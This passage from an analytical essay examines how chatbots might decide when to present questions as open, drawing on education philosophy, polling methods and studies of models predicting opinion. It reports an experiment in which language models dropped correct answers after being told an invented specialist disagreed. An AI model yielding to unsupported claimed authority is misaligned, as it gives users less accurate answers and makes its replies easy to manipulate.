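Newer surveys ask slightly different questions, but they don't suggest that the public has moved towards the scientists' view. In October 2019, 51% of American adults told Pew that modified food was worse for health than other food, 41% that it made no difference and 7% that it was better, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *51% of Americans say GMO-derived food is unhealthy* (2020). IFIC (2025), a food information group with industry backing, asked 3,000 Americans in March 2025 for their view of using biotechnology in food production. Some 37% had an unfavourable view, up from 27% in 2016, and 20% had a favourable one. Someone can dislike the technology because of the companies that sell it and still think the food is safe, so the 2025 figures don't extend the earlier series. Pew's figure for scientists is now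 twelve years old, but it isn't the only evidence of a consensus. The US National Academies reported in 2016 that experts agreed the food was safe, and an expert panel in Japan reached the same conclusion in 2019.

### Three tests from the classroom

Philosophers of education have argued for decades about when a teacher should present a question as open. They call teaching directive if the teacher intends to persuade students that a claim is true or false, and non-directive otherwise. This distinction is close to the one between a model that endorses a position and one that stays neutral. Philosophers have proposed three rival tests for deciding when teaching should be directive.

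Under the behavioural criterion, a question is open if people disagree about it. A rule that counts disagreement among the general public is a version of this criterion. Bertucio (2016), in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion*, traces the criterion to a 1971 proposal by Charles Bailey. In 1981, Robert Dearden proposed the epistemic criterion, under which a question is open only if people can hold contrary views on it without going against reason. Petrovic (2016), in *On the Nature of Controversy as Pedagogy*, defines the political criterion, under which a question is open if the public values of a liberal democracy, such as its commitment to basic rights, do not already imply an answer.

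Michael Hand, the best-known defender of Dearden's test, thinks Bailey's behavioural test treats too many questions as open. In a guide to Hand's work in *Reading Task*, Aldridge (2026) explains that some people deny the Earth is round, but no teacher should present its shape as an open question. In 2014, a California school asked 13- and 14-year-olds to examine whether the Holocaust had happened or was propaganda. Bailey's test would allow this assignment because Holocaust deniers exist.

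Hand also warns that if a teacher stays neutral whenever people disagree, her students will conclude that "consensus, rather than evidence or argument, is the proper warrant for belief". Tillson (2017) objects in *When to teach for belief* that a maths teacher who sets a problem without giving the answer doesn't lead students to think there is no answer, because they understand that she wants them to work it out. This reply seems weaker for chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a food is safe hasn't agreed to work out the answer herself, and if she gets arguments for both sides, she may reasonably infer that nobody knows.

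Tillson defends the epistemic criterion on different grounds, and only for questions where a false belief could do serious harm. He imagines a heavy smoker with lung cancer who asks his doctor why nobody told him that smoking causes it. The doctor replies, "You never asked." The doctor has done something wrong, and on Tillson's view a teacher who presents the link between smoking and cancer as one opinion among several does something similar. Presumably a chatbot that presented the link this way would too.

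Hand rejects the political criterion because it was designed to settle what the state may compel, which is a bad guide to what a teacher may recommend. A teacher can persuade with reasons rather than threats. For example, a state should not force citizens to exercise or eat vegetables, since these are private matters, but a school can still encourage both. The same reasoning counts against the argument from legitimacy, which bases a chatbot's limits on a theory about state power.

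In *Should we teach homosexuality as a controversial issue?* (2007), Hand applied the epistemic criterion to a moral question on which many people still disagreed. He examined three arguments that homosexual acts are wrong, found none rationally defensible, and concluded that schools should teach that such acts are morally acceptable. Petrovic reached the same conclusion using the political criterion. Under the behavioural criterion, schools would have had to treat the question as open for as long as enough people objected.

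Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, who studied how American teachers handle politics in class, separate empirical questions from policy questions, which also involve values, and say that either kind can be settled or open. They think it irresponsible to teach human-caused climate change as an open empirical question merely because politicians dispute it. How a government should respond is an open policy question. A model that followed this approach would give a plain answer on the cause of warming and a balanced one on a carbon tax, even if the user asked about both in one sentence.

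For political issues, Hess and McAvoy favour the politically authentic criterion, under which an issue is open if it has traction in real politics, for instance on ballots, in courts or in party platforms. This differs from the political criterion, because a party can campaign against a basic right. They accept that some classroom debates will then include irrational positions, because students need to be ready for the arguments they will meet as citizens. Chatbot users are citizens too and need to know what the parties are saying, but a model can describe a party's position accurately without treating it as reasonable.

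### Who decides what is reasonable?

Under the epistemic criterion, the difficulty lies in judging arguments rather than counting people. David Archard objects that sincere, careful people may never agree on whether a reason is good or bad. Hand replies that in practice conscientious people have reached rational agreement on important questions in most areas of life, including which moral reasons are good. Bertucio finds this hard to reconcile with public arguments about abortion, euthanasia and torture, in which people often dispute the quality of the other side's reasons.

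Dearden himself asked what would happen if serious people disagreed about whether a question was open, and wondered whether the outcome would depend on "who is finally in a position to enforce his view". In schools, many teachers make that decision, and a student who has a bad teacher one year may have a better one the next, whereas a chatbot's developer decides for every user at once.

Hand also defined reason as the public knowledge, critical standards and methods of checking that people have developed so far, which means it changes over time. This works well for his example, the far side of the Moon, about which people could reasonably disagree until they had a way of seeing it. Bertucio points out that it works badly for morality. If reason means the standards of the day, no society can have worse moral standards than another, and a defence of slavery that satisfied educated opinion in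 1850 would not have been contrary to reason. The epistemic criterion would then give the same result as a poll of educated people. A defender could appeal to timeless standards instead, but Petrovic says that Hand would then have to explain where they come from and why they apply to everyone. In *Revisited* (2025), Hand reviews the objections and still defends the criterion.

Bertucio goes too far when he concludes that the epistemic criterion reduces to the behavioural one. A developer that declares a question settled can publish its reasons, and critics can show that those reasons are bad. They can check a head count for accuracy, but it contains no reasons to criticise. Such criticism is most effective where people share standards of evidence, as they mostly do about food safety, and much less so where they start from different moral premises. Even there, as Dearden noted, people often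 agree that a question is open while disagreeing about the answer.

Public disagreement about a settled question can also grow, sometimes without any new evidence. According to Pew Research Center, the share of American adults who said there was no solid evidence of global warming rose from 11% to 25% between 2009 and 2014. Over the same period, the share of scientists in the American Association for the Advancement of Science who attributed warming mostly to human activity rose from 84% to 87%. A model that divided its answer according to public opinion would have more than doubled the space it gave to the claim that there was no solid evidence of warming, even though agreement among scientists had grown slightly.

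Experts can also reopen a question, or be slow to close one. Tillson suggests that Darwin's theory of evolution already counted as knowledge while biologists were still divided over it. He still thinks teachers should wait for the experts to agree, because most teachers cannot assess the evidence themselves. If a model follows the same advice, it will present a correct new theory as one view among several for some time. That delay seems acceptable if the model describes the new theory accurately and updates its answer when the evidence changes. Giving the old consensus without mentioning the challenge is a harder mistake to correct, because users will not know there is anything to check.

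For the United States, the three criteria give these results on the test questions:

| Question | Behavioural: do people disagree? | Epistemic: are contrary views reasonable? | Political: do public values leave it open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is genetically modified food safe to eat? | Open among the public, settled among scientists | Settled: it is safe | Does not apply to a factual question |
| Does a higher minimum wage cost jobs? | Open | Open | Does not apply to a factual question |
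| Should the death penalty be abolished? | Open | Open, unless one side's arguments all fail | Open |
| Should slavery be legal? | Settled now, open in 1850 | Settled now; in 1850, depends on whether standards of reason are timeless | Settled now; in 1850 the Constitution protected slavery |

The political criterion does not sensibly apply to the first two questions. Read literally, it would make every scientific fact controversial, because a commitment to basic rights implies nothing about toxicology. On slavery, only an epistemic criterion with timeless standards would clearly have given the right answer in 1850, and only if the people applying it had recognised those standards.

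### Which country?

Several of these results would change in another country. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids the death penalty, so under the political criterion the question is settled there, whatever individual Europeans think. The US Constitution refers to capital crimes, and many states still have the penalty. A model that used the political criterion and followed the user's location would tell someone in Paris that the death penalty is wrong but give someone in Houston the case for each side.

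Opinion on factual questions also varies. Pew Research Center's *Many publics around world doubt safety of genetically modified foods* (2020) reports surveys of adults in 20 places between October 2019 and March 2020. Across these places, a median of 48% thought genetically modified food was unsafe, 13% thought it was safe and 37% said they didn't know enough to answer. Agreement was highest in Russia, where 70% called the food unsafe. In Australia, 31% called it safe and 31% called it unsafe.

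With a cut-off of 35%, a model that counted national opinion would treat the question as settled in Russia, where only 30% fell outside the largest camp, and as open in Australia. A user asking about the same bag of maize could be told in Moscow that it was dangerous and in Sydney that there were good arguments on both sides. For empirical questions, a national reference population makes little sense unless the facts differ by place, as they might if the user asks whether tap water is safe to drink.

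The case for considering where people live is stronger for value questions, because people who live under the same laws have to settle their disputes with one another. A Norwegian's view on American gun laws has less claim on an American legislature than a Texan's does. This supports describing the local debate in detail, including current law and each party's proposals, much more strongly than it supports letting local agreement decide what the model endorses. If 95% of adults in a country thought that women should need a husband's permission to work, a model following the rule would stop being neutral, and if it followed the majority, it would endorse that requirement.

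Measuring disagreement worldwide avoids favouring any one country but has its own problems. The median in Pew's surveys gives Australia the same weight as India, which has about fifty times as many people. Counting people instead of countries would let India and a few other large countries dominate the result. Neither method would produce a global figure, because the surveys covered no country in Africa. A worldwide count can also make a dispute look open even where people settled it long ago, or hide one that matters intensely in a single small country.

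A developer could instead measure disagreement within the user's own community. But communities overlap, and a country's average can hide large differences between groups. In 2014, 47% of American men and 28% of American women told Pew Research Center that genetically modified food was safe. The model would also have to infer which group a user belongs to. The language of her prompt can change the model's answer, but it is weak evidence of where she lives, since a question in Spanish could come from Madrid, Lima or Chicago.

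Even if a chatbot correctly guesses a user's community, counting only that community's views could serve the user badly. A teenager who has begun to doubt the teachings of his close-knit religious community may ask a chatbot because everyone around him accepts them. If the chatbot counted only his neighbours' views, it would find no disagreement and give him their answer.

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec limits local variation in the company's own consumer products. Except where the law requires more, localisation may change only "guidelines", the lowest-ranking defaults, so a national version of ChatGPT may not change higher-ranking principles to suit local opinion.

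### Which experts?

Counting only experts solves the problem of the Russian and Australian maize, but the developer still has to decide who the experts are. Pew's scientists came from every discipline, and anyone can join AAAS. A looser definition of expert changes the result considerably. Among Americans with a college degree, 49% thought modified food was safe and 47% thought it was unsafe. In the Netherlands, Pew found that half of people with more than a secondary education and at least three science courses called it safe, compared with 27% of those with the same level of education but fewer science courses.

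Counting only specialists makes less difference on climate change. Among AAAS members who specialised in the earth sciences, 89% said that human activity was the main cause, compared with 87% of all members. An analysis of publications by climate researchers, cited by Pew Research Center, found that 97–98% of the researchers supported the main findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews the research. A model with a 25% cut-off for dissent would give a plain answer whichever group it used. A model with a sliding scale might give sceptics a paragraph at 13% dissent but only a passing mention at 2%.

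Which experts to count often depends on how the question is worded. Toxicologists can say whether modified maize is safe to eat, but ecologists can better judge whether it is safe to plant. On the minimum wage, labour economists who estimate job losses know more about the evidence than economists who study exchange rates. Restaurant owners know things about hiring that neither group does, but they have money at stake, as do scientists who work for seed companies. Leaving such people out loses some knowledge, but including them gives critics a reason to distrust the count.

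Choosing people by specialism can also bias the result towards beliefs they held before they specialised. A survey of philosophers of religion might find more believers than a survey of all philosophers. Perhaps the specialists know the arguments better, or perhaps people who already believe in God are more likely to take up the subject, but the survey alone would not show which. The same doubt applies to any field that people enter because they are already committed to its conclusions.

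Users may also reject the experts a developer has chosen. Kikuchi (2026) reports in *Americans’ confidence in scientists* that most Americans still trust scientists to act in the public's best interests, but fewer do than before the COVID-19 pandemic. This is a reason to explain the evidence as well as report the consensus, but it doesn't justify polling less qualified people.

A model that has been given the evidence can also defer too readily to claimed expertise. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) gave five language models 1,989 yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and law, each with a passage meant to settle it. After a model answered, they told it, without giving reasons, that another assistant specializing in the subject disagreed, and asked it to reconsider. All five models became less accurate, by between 1.9 and 16.1 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini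 abandoned 16.9% of its correct answers when the dissenter was described as a specialist and 10% when it was anonymous.

Even a fairly discerning model can lose accuracy this way. If it starts with 90 correct answers out of 100 and gives up a tenth of them, it must correct nine of its ten mistakes to break even. That means being nine times as willing to change a wrong answer as a right one. Of four newer models that Tang and Lin tried on a smaller set of questions, only Claude Opus 4.8 was selective enough not to lose accuracy. The specialists were invented and always took the opposite side, so their dissent carried far less information than a real split among toxicologists would. The experiment still suggests that a model should check what the experts' disagreement is based on before it becomes more neutral.

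Expertise is hardest to apply to value questions. In the 2014 surveys, 89% of scientists favoured using animals in research, compared with 47% of the public, while 50% of the public were against it. Scientists know more than most people about what the experiments involve and which treatments have come from them, but that knowledge does not determine how much an animal's suffering matters compared with a patient's. Many scientists also depend on such research for their careers. Public opinion differed by sex, with 60% of men in favour and 62% of women against. A model that treated the scientists' view as a consensus would endorse animal research, even though most people consider the question at least partly moral.

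Moral philosophers can spot a contradiction or a missing premise in a moral argument better than most people, and a model can learn from them which arguments on each side are strongest. It is less clear that this skill makes their conclusions more reliable, since nobody has a neutral test of moral judgement. So on the death penalty, a developer could ask criminologists whether executions deter murder and legal scholars how often courts convict innocent people. For disagreement about whether the state may kill a guilty person, the developer would have to look to the public, and would still have to choose which country's public to count.

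## How disagreement is measured and how the measurement fails

A developer that has chosen whose views to count still has to turn those views into a number. Suppose it has a good poll of a country's adults on whether to abolish the death penalty, with five possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Statisticians and economists have several ways to score how divided the answers are, and the scores can conflict. The poll can also measure people's views inaccurately, which may make a model too neutral or not neutral enough.

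### Four ways to score a split

Number the answers from 1 to *K*, and let *p*ₖ be the share of people who choose answer *k*.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Margin between the top two answers | *M* = largest *p*ₖ − second-largest *p*ₖ |
| Normalised entropy | *H* = −(Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ) ÷ ln *K* |
| Variance | *V* = Σ *p*ₖ(*k* − *μ*)², where *μ* is the average answer |
| Polarisation index | *P* = Σᵢ Σⱼ *p*ᵢ^(1+*α*) *p*ⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ, where *d*ᵢⱼ is the number of steps between answers *i* and *j* |

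A wide margin *M* means little disagreement, so a rule would use 1 − *M* to measure disagreement. Normalised entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people spread evenly over all the options. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well language models predict human answers, uses it to sort questions from near-consensus to wide disagreement. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean answer, so it is much higher when people are split between opposite ends of the scale than when they are split between neighbouring answers.

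The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed the polarisation index in 1994. They considered a society polarised when people identify with a large group and feel far from another one. The index adds up the distances between every pair of answers, with extra weight for people in large groups. The exponent *α*, which they allowed to range from just above 0 to about 1.6, controls that extra weight. The figures below use *α* = 1.

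| Population | Share giving each answer (%) | 1 − *M* | Entropy | Variance | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hostile camps | 50/0/0/0/50 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Mostly undecided | 5/10/70/10/5 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Evenly spread | 20/20/20/20/20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.32 |
| Close neighbours | 0/50/50/0/0 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The mostly undecided population scores as more divided than the two hostile camps on entropy, because its answers cover five options rather than two. On variance, the hostile camps score almost seven times as high. With an entropy cut-off of 0.5, a model would give a balanced answer to a question on which 70% of people choose the middle option, but take a side on the question that splits the country in half, even though neither side has a majority.

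Entropy also depends on how many answers the pollster offers. Two equal camps score 1 on a yes-or-no question, but the same people with the same opinions score 0.43 if they split evenly between the two ends of a five-point scale.

On a yes-or-no question, the four measures always rank populations in the same order, since each depends only on how close the split is to 50–50. A developer could avoid the conflict between measures by asking only yes-or-no questions, but it could then no longer distinguish mild from strong opposition. Variance and the polarisation index make no sense for questions whose answers have no natural order, such as which of four taxes to cut first, because there is no distance between the answers.

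For value questions with ordered answers, variance and the polarisation index fit the reasons for neutrality better than entropy does. A developer worried about siding with half a country against the other half needs to know whether the public is split into opposed camps. Entropy ignores the order of the answers, so it gives an even split between the two extremes the same score as an even split between two neighbouring answers.

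### When chance decides the answer

A poll reaches only a sample of people, so chance can put a question on the wrong side of a threshold. Suppose 24% of adults fall outside the largest camp, just under the 25% cut-off used in earlier examples, so the model should answer plainly. In a random sample of 1,000, the standard error is √(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 1,000), or 1.35 percentage points. A little over a fifth of such polls would find more than 25%, which would lead the model to give a balanced answer instead. Two polls taken in the same week would fall on opposite sides of the cut-off about a third of the time.

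The margin is even noisier, because one person who switches from the leading answer to the runner-up reduces it by two votes. When 1,000 respondents split evenly between two answers, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for each answer's share and 3.2 points for the margin.

Disagreement is also harder to measure in small groups. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers with those of groups in the World Values Survey, an international poll, and warns that a group of 15 respondents gives a much less stable distribution than one of 350. Entropy from a small sample is also too low on average, because rare answers are often missing. If a population is spread evenly over five answers, its true entropy is 1, but samples of 15 will average about 0.91. A model that measured disagreement within small communities would therefore tend to be less neutral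 than it should be.

One correction is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the poll's respondents to measure how much the result varies. *Cultural Misalignment* uses it to identify the groups that models misrepresent most, ranking them by the lower end of a 95% interval so that a tiny group does not top the list by luck.

A developer could likewise require the whole confidence interval to lie above the cut-off before the model becomes neutral. With 1,000 respondents and a 25% cut-off, the poll would have to find about 28% dissent. That would prevent some needless balancing, but the model would answer plainly on some questions where true dissent was 26% or 27%.

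### Wording and order

In 1941 the pollster Donald Rugg asked some Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should forbid them. About 62% said the country should not allow the speeches, but only 46% said it should forbid them. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in *Investigating variation in replicability*, a project with 36 samples and 6,344 participants, most of them American, and found an even larger effect.

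Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* gives Rugg's results as 75% and 54%, probably because those figures leave out people with no opinion. Dissent from the majority was therefore 25% under one wording and 46% under the other. Frankovic also describes a 1989 test in which 19% of Americans said the law should forbid marriages between Black and white people, while 32% said it should not allow them. With a 25% cut-off, a model would give a plain answer about interracial marriage if the developer had used the "forbid" question and a balanced answer if the developer had used the "allow" question.

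Based on four experiments with 1,008 German adults, *Not forbidding isn't allowing* attributes the gap to indifferent people, who are unwilling to endorse either forbidding or allowing something. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* concludes instead that people with similar attitudes translate them differently into answers to the two questions, and that both wordings are equally valid. If so, there is no true figure for dissent between 19% and 32% that a better question would reveal.

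The order of questions also affects answers. In a 1950 experiment, Americans were more willing to let communist reporters into the United States if they had first been asked whether communist countries should admit American reporters. Klein and colleagues found the same effect when they asked about North Korea. They also confirmed that people agree more with a quotation when they like its supposed author. A poll that names the politician behind a policy may therefore measure feelings about the politician.

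The wording of a survey question can make a model too neutral or not neutral enough, depending on which version the developer picks. Pollsters check for this effect by putting different versions to random halves of a sample. Frankovic says that gaps of ten points or more are the exception, and in another 1989 test, 34% would "forbid" a speech by a communist and 35% would "not allow" it. If two versions produce different results, a developer can treat the gap as part of the uncertainty.

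Stray and colleagues took a simpler approach in their study of which answers people approve of. They searched hundreds of past survey questions and chose one "canonical" question for each issue. This stops a developer from picking whichever wording suits it each time, but any bias in the chosen wording remains.

### Opinions people make up on the spot

Some respondents answer questions they have never thought about. Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, reviews the political scientist Philip Converse's work on a panel of Americans interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and the dispute that followed. People's answers to the same policy question two years apart correlated only loosely, at about 0.3 to 0.5. If people had been changing their minds, answers four years apart should have matched less well than answers two years apart, but they typically matched just as well. Converse concluded that many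 people had no real opinion and were choosing more or less at random. On one question, about the government's role in power and housing, a model that divided respondents into people with fixed opinions and people answering at random fitted almost perfectly.

Christopher Achen and other critics replied that vague questions, rather than a lack of opinions, could explain the same instability. Smith thinks the evidence supports the claim that people guess a good deal, but he sees a continuum from settled convictions to no opinion rather than two separate groups.

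Questions about things that don't exist give more direct evidence. In 1980 George Bishop and colleagues reported that a third of people in the Cincinnati area took sides on a fictitious Public Affairs Act. *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) found that a significant minority of Britons also evaluated policies that did not exist.

Random guessing pushes poll results towards an even split. If a share *g* of respondents guess on a yes-or-no question and a share *q* of the others say no, the poll records (1 − *g*)*q* + *g*/2 saying no. Suppose 40% guess, and 90% of the people with a real view say yes. The poll then records 0.6 × 10% + 20%, or 26%, saying no, which is enough to trigger a balanced answer even though only 10% of the people with a real view say no.

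People who make up an answer sometimes infer it from the wording of the question. Many of those who gave a view on the Monetary Control Act, a little-known bill about bank regulation, seem to have assumed from its name that it would control inflation, and supported it for that reason. If most people read the same meaning into a name, a poll can record a consensus on something almost nobody has heard of, and a model that relied on that poll to decide how neutral to be would not be neutral enough.

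People can have real opinions about a policy without knowing the facts about it. Smith's example is the minimum wage. A free-market conservative may oppose raising it on principle without knowing what it is now, and a supporter of welfare programmes may favour raising it because the money would go to poorer people. But neither has shown that they know anything about whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, so their answers to that question deserve much less weight than their views on the policy.

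Pollsters usually correct for this by making it easy to say "don't know". Offering that answer explicitly typically raises the share who choose it by 20 to 25 percentage points. In Bishop's work, first asking people whether they had an opinion cut the share with views on the Public Affairs Act from a third to about a tenth. But some people who don't take sides have thought about the issue and are torn. In the 1956 election survey, about 34% of the answers on neither side came from people who were unsure or said it depended, and about 61% from people who said they had no opinion.

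Dropping everyone who says "don't know" can also make the measurement worse, because widespread uncertainty can then look like consensus. In a country that matched the median of Pew's 20 surveys on genetically modified food, leaving out the 37% who didn't know enough to say would raise the share who thought it unsafe from 48% to 79% and reduce measured dissent to 21%. It would be better to report the share without an opinion separately, since a high figure means that the poll provides little evidence about the food.

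### Insincere and partisan answers

Many online polls recruit volunteers through banner ads and social media instead of choosing people at random. In December 2023, one of these opt-in polls found that 20% of American adults under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". Pew Research Center put the same question to 5,140 adults from a panel it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses, and 3% of those under 30 agreed (*Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*). The opt-in poll also found that 48% of young adults thought abortion should always be illegal or legal only in special circumstances, while Pew found 23%.

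Pew Research Center attributes such errors to people who rush through surveys for a reward without answering sincerely. When it asked opt-in respondents in 2022 whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, 12% of those under 30 said yes, as did 24% of those who identified as Hispanic. Some may have lied about their age or ethnicity to get past screening questions. A fairly small share of such respondents can make a rare view look much more common. If 18% of respondents agreed with every statement, a view held by 3% of the others would appear to have about 20% support.

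Unreliable answers in opt-in polls mostly make a model too neutral, because they inflate fringe views. On abortion, a reading of 48% instead of 23% makes young adults look evenly split, when the lower figure would fall below a 25% cut-off. Random sampling is the best correction, and asking respondents whether they have a submarine licence can help identify people to exclude. Opt-in polls can still predict elections about as well as traditional polls. Stray and colleagues recruited their participants through Prolific, an online panel, and ran quality checks on them.

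Even people who pay attention sometimes give the answer that flatters their party. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock and colleagues (2015) asked Americans factual questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently, such as how the economy had done under a particular president. When they offered small payments for correct answers, the gap between the parties shrank by more than half. When they also paid people for admitting they didn't know, the gap shrank by about 80%.

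Unpaid polls can therefore exaggerate disagreement about facts and make a model too neutral on them. Paying people for correct answers only partly corrects this, because some may give the answer they expect the researchers to mark as correct rather than the one they believe. It also requires a question with a known answer, so it can't be used for questions such as whether the state may execute a murderer.

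### Opinions people hide

Where dissent is dangerous, polls record too little disagreement. A list experiment can get more honest answers. Researchers give half of a sample a list of harmless statements and ask only how many are true of them. The other half get the same list with a sensitive statement added, such as "I support the government". If the average count is 2.0 for the short list and 2.7 for the long one, about 70% of people support the government, but no individual has revealed a view.

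When Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) asked respondents in China directly, over 90% expressed support for the Communist Party, but their list experiments put support between 50% and 70%. A model with a 25% cut-off would treat support for the party as a consensus based on the direct answers, but as a divided question based on the list experiments.

Fear does not always distort polls this much. Frye and colleagues (2017) ran list experiments on support for Vladimir Putin in Russia in early 2015 and got about 80%, within ten points of the figure from direct questions. List experiments have large sampling errors. If the number of items each respondent reports has a standard deviation of 1, a sample of 1,000 gives a standard error of about 6 percentage points, compared with at most 1.6 for a direct question. Respondents may distrust the researchers even in a list experiment, so actual dissent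 could be higher than either method finds.

Milder social pressure has a similar effect in free countries. Smith notes that people overstate behaviour that reflects well on them, such as voting, and that someone with an unpopular opinion may say "don't know" as a compromise between honesty and politeness. A model that relied on such a poll would underestimate disagreement.

Repression can also affect the text used to train models. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that American academics found that government-influenced text in other languages could change the answers of US-built models. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT said it is not generally considered one. When asked in Chinese, it said the answer depends on how you define democracy.

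The Meta Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, separately tested ten commercial models. It found them much more likely to criticise the authorities in places such as Japan and the United States than in places that punish criticism, such as Saudi Arabia and Thailand. The board could not determine why. Either biased training data or a company's caution about legal risk could produce this pattern. Neither study measured public opinion, but they suggest that a developer should not treat a lack of criticism in a model's answers, or in text from a repressive country, as evidence of agreement.

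The same problem would have affected any measurement of opinion on slavery in 1850. Southern states punished people who spread abolitionist writing, so a count of what Southerners published would have found less dissent than there was.

### Annotators and online text

Developers already have another source of data on disagreement in annotators, the people they employ to label examples for training and testing, for instance by marking whether a comment is hateful. Researchers have often treated disagreement between annotators as error and kept only the majority's label. *Recalibrating the Compass* (Peng and Yang, 2025), a review of how social scientists use language models, discusses comparing a model's labels with the whole distribution of human labels instead. Annotators may disagree because they are careless, but they may also read the same comment differently for good reasons.

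A small group of annotators will often all agree on a comment that divides the wider population. Suppose that 80% of people would call a comment acceptable and 20% would call it hateful. Three annotators chosen at random will all agree with probability 0.8³ + 0.2³, or 52%, so about half of such comments would appear to cause no disagreement. With five annotators, it would still be about a third. Annotators from similar backgrounds will agree even more often, and a model that learned from their labels would not be neutral enough. Vague instructions raise measured disagreement, since annotators may disagree about the task rather than the comment. A developer can correct for these problems by using more annotators from a wider range of backgrounds, keeping each person's label, and asking some of them to label the same comment twice.

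Counting what people write online costs less than polling and covers far more topics, but it measures how much people write rather than how many hold each view. If 5% of people hold one view and write 20 posts each, while the other 95% write one post each, the small group produces slightly more than half of the text. A model that learned about opinion from this text would estimate a nearly even split. Organised campaigns to create doubt exploit this. The count can also understate disagreement where critics fear punishment or a group has little internet access. Counting authors instead of posts reduces the distortion from prolific writers, but researchers usually don't know who the authors are, so they can't weight them to match a population as pollsters do.

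### Asking a model what people think

A chatbot that follows a disagreement rule usually relies on its own estimate of what people think. Researchers have tested these estimates either by asking a model to play many individuals and tallying the answers, or by asking it to estimate the whole distribution at once. The choice of method makes a large difference.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared two ways of predicting survey answers with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The model predicted how 20 groups, defined by race, gender and ideology, answered 84 policy questions in a 2022 survey of about 60,000 American adults. When it played a member of a group 20 times, it often gave the same answer every time, and the standard deviation of its answers was on average 0.423 lower than that of real people's answers.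 When it estimated the distribution of a group's answers directly, the standard deviation was 0.042 too high. The direct estimate was closer to the real distribution in 77% of cases.

These errors affect a disagreement rule in opposite ways. A tally of simulated people would make almost every question look settled, so a model that used it would not be neutral enough. Direct estimates are much better but tend to be too wide where people mostly agree, so a model that used them would be too neutral on those questions, where false balance is a danger. Gong and colleagues could predict much of the error in the spread from the question and the group, even for questions they had held back for testing. A developer could therefore estimate a prediction's likely error and adjust for it.

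Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, also found that direct estimates did better. They tested two Claude and two Llama models on ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, and 16 questions from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. They measured the gap between real and predicted distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

| Survey | Direct estimate | Single answers, tallied |
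|---|---|---|
| American attitudes | 0.011–0.023 | 0.056–0.090 |
| Values in 63 countries (direct estimate excludes the smallest model) | 0.037–0.046 | 0.23–0.38 |

The smallest model failed to give a usable distribution for most of the international questions. More worryingly, all the models exaggerated how much people's opinions depend on who they are. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' predictions. The gaps they predicted between groups were two to four times as large as the real ones.

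A rule based on conflict between groups would overestimate that conflict and make the model too neutral. Counting only disagreement within the user's own group would leave it not neutral enough, because a model that represents all conservatives as agreeing about banks, for example, will underestimate the disagreement among them. Larger models were no better in this respect.

In SimBench, the broadest test, Hu and colleagues tested 45 models on 20 datasets covering moral dilemmas, economic choices and opinion surveys. A model scores 100 if it perfectly predicts how people's answers are distributed, and 0 if it assigns an equal share to every answer. In simplified form, the score is 100 × (1 − *T*(real, predicted) ÷ *T*(real, even)), where *T* is the share of people who would have to change their answer to turn one distribution into the other.

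The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, which is weak. For the mostly undecided population in the worked example, a model would score 40 by predicting that everyone would choose the middle answer, which means predicting no disagreement. To match that prediction, 30% of people would have to change their answer, compared with 50% to match a prediction of an even spread.

Hu and colleagues also compared 13 models before and after the training that makes them follow instructions. This training improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed, but the benefit shrank as entropy rose, disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss on the most divided questions. This is probably because a model first learns to imitate all kinds of text, then learns to find the one answer that people reward most. Public chatbots have had this later training, so they have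 lost some accuracy on the questions that a disagreement rule most needs to identify. Giving models more time to reason did not help.

These are averages over many questions, and models can make much larger errors on a single question. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) asked three models to predict how 340 Americans had answered two questions about vaccines in 2022, using facts such as each person's age, education and party. Only 4% of these people disagreed that vaccines are safe.

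| Source | Disagree that vaccines are safe | Variance compared with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 4% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34% | 1.64 |

With a 25% cut-off, a developer that relied on Claude's predictions would give a balanced answer about vaccine safety, even though hardly anyone in the sample thought vaccines were unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini's predictions would have led to the right verdict on that question, but they underestimated variety so much that a developer using them could miss real disputes elsewhere. Gemini 3 Flash predicted about the right variance (0.91) but put 63% of people in a single category. All three models almost never predicted "neither agree nor disagree", which 26% of respondents chose.

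A simple statistical model that used the same six facts about each person matched the real distribution of views on vaccine safety more closely than any of the three language models did. The language models were also less accurate about Republicans than about Democrats. Claude's average error was 1.62 steps on the five-point scale for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats, which suggests that it overestimated Republican doubt about vaccines.

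Better prompts do not reliably correct the problem. Huang and Lee found that a more formal prompt raised Claude's agreement with individual respondents on the second question, about trust in government oversight of vaccine safety, but made its overall distribution of answers worse. *Beyond Averages* (2026) reports a similar split between two kinds of accuracy in a shopping survey. Several models predicted well which combinations of brand and promotion people would prefer, with correlations above 0.85, but the models' answers varied much less than people's did.

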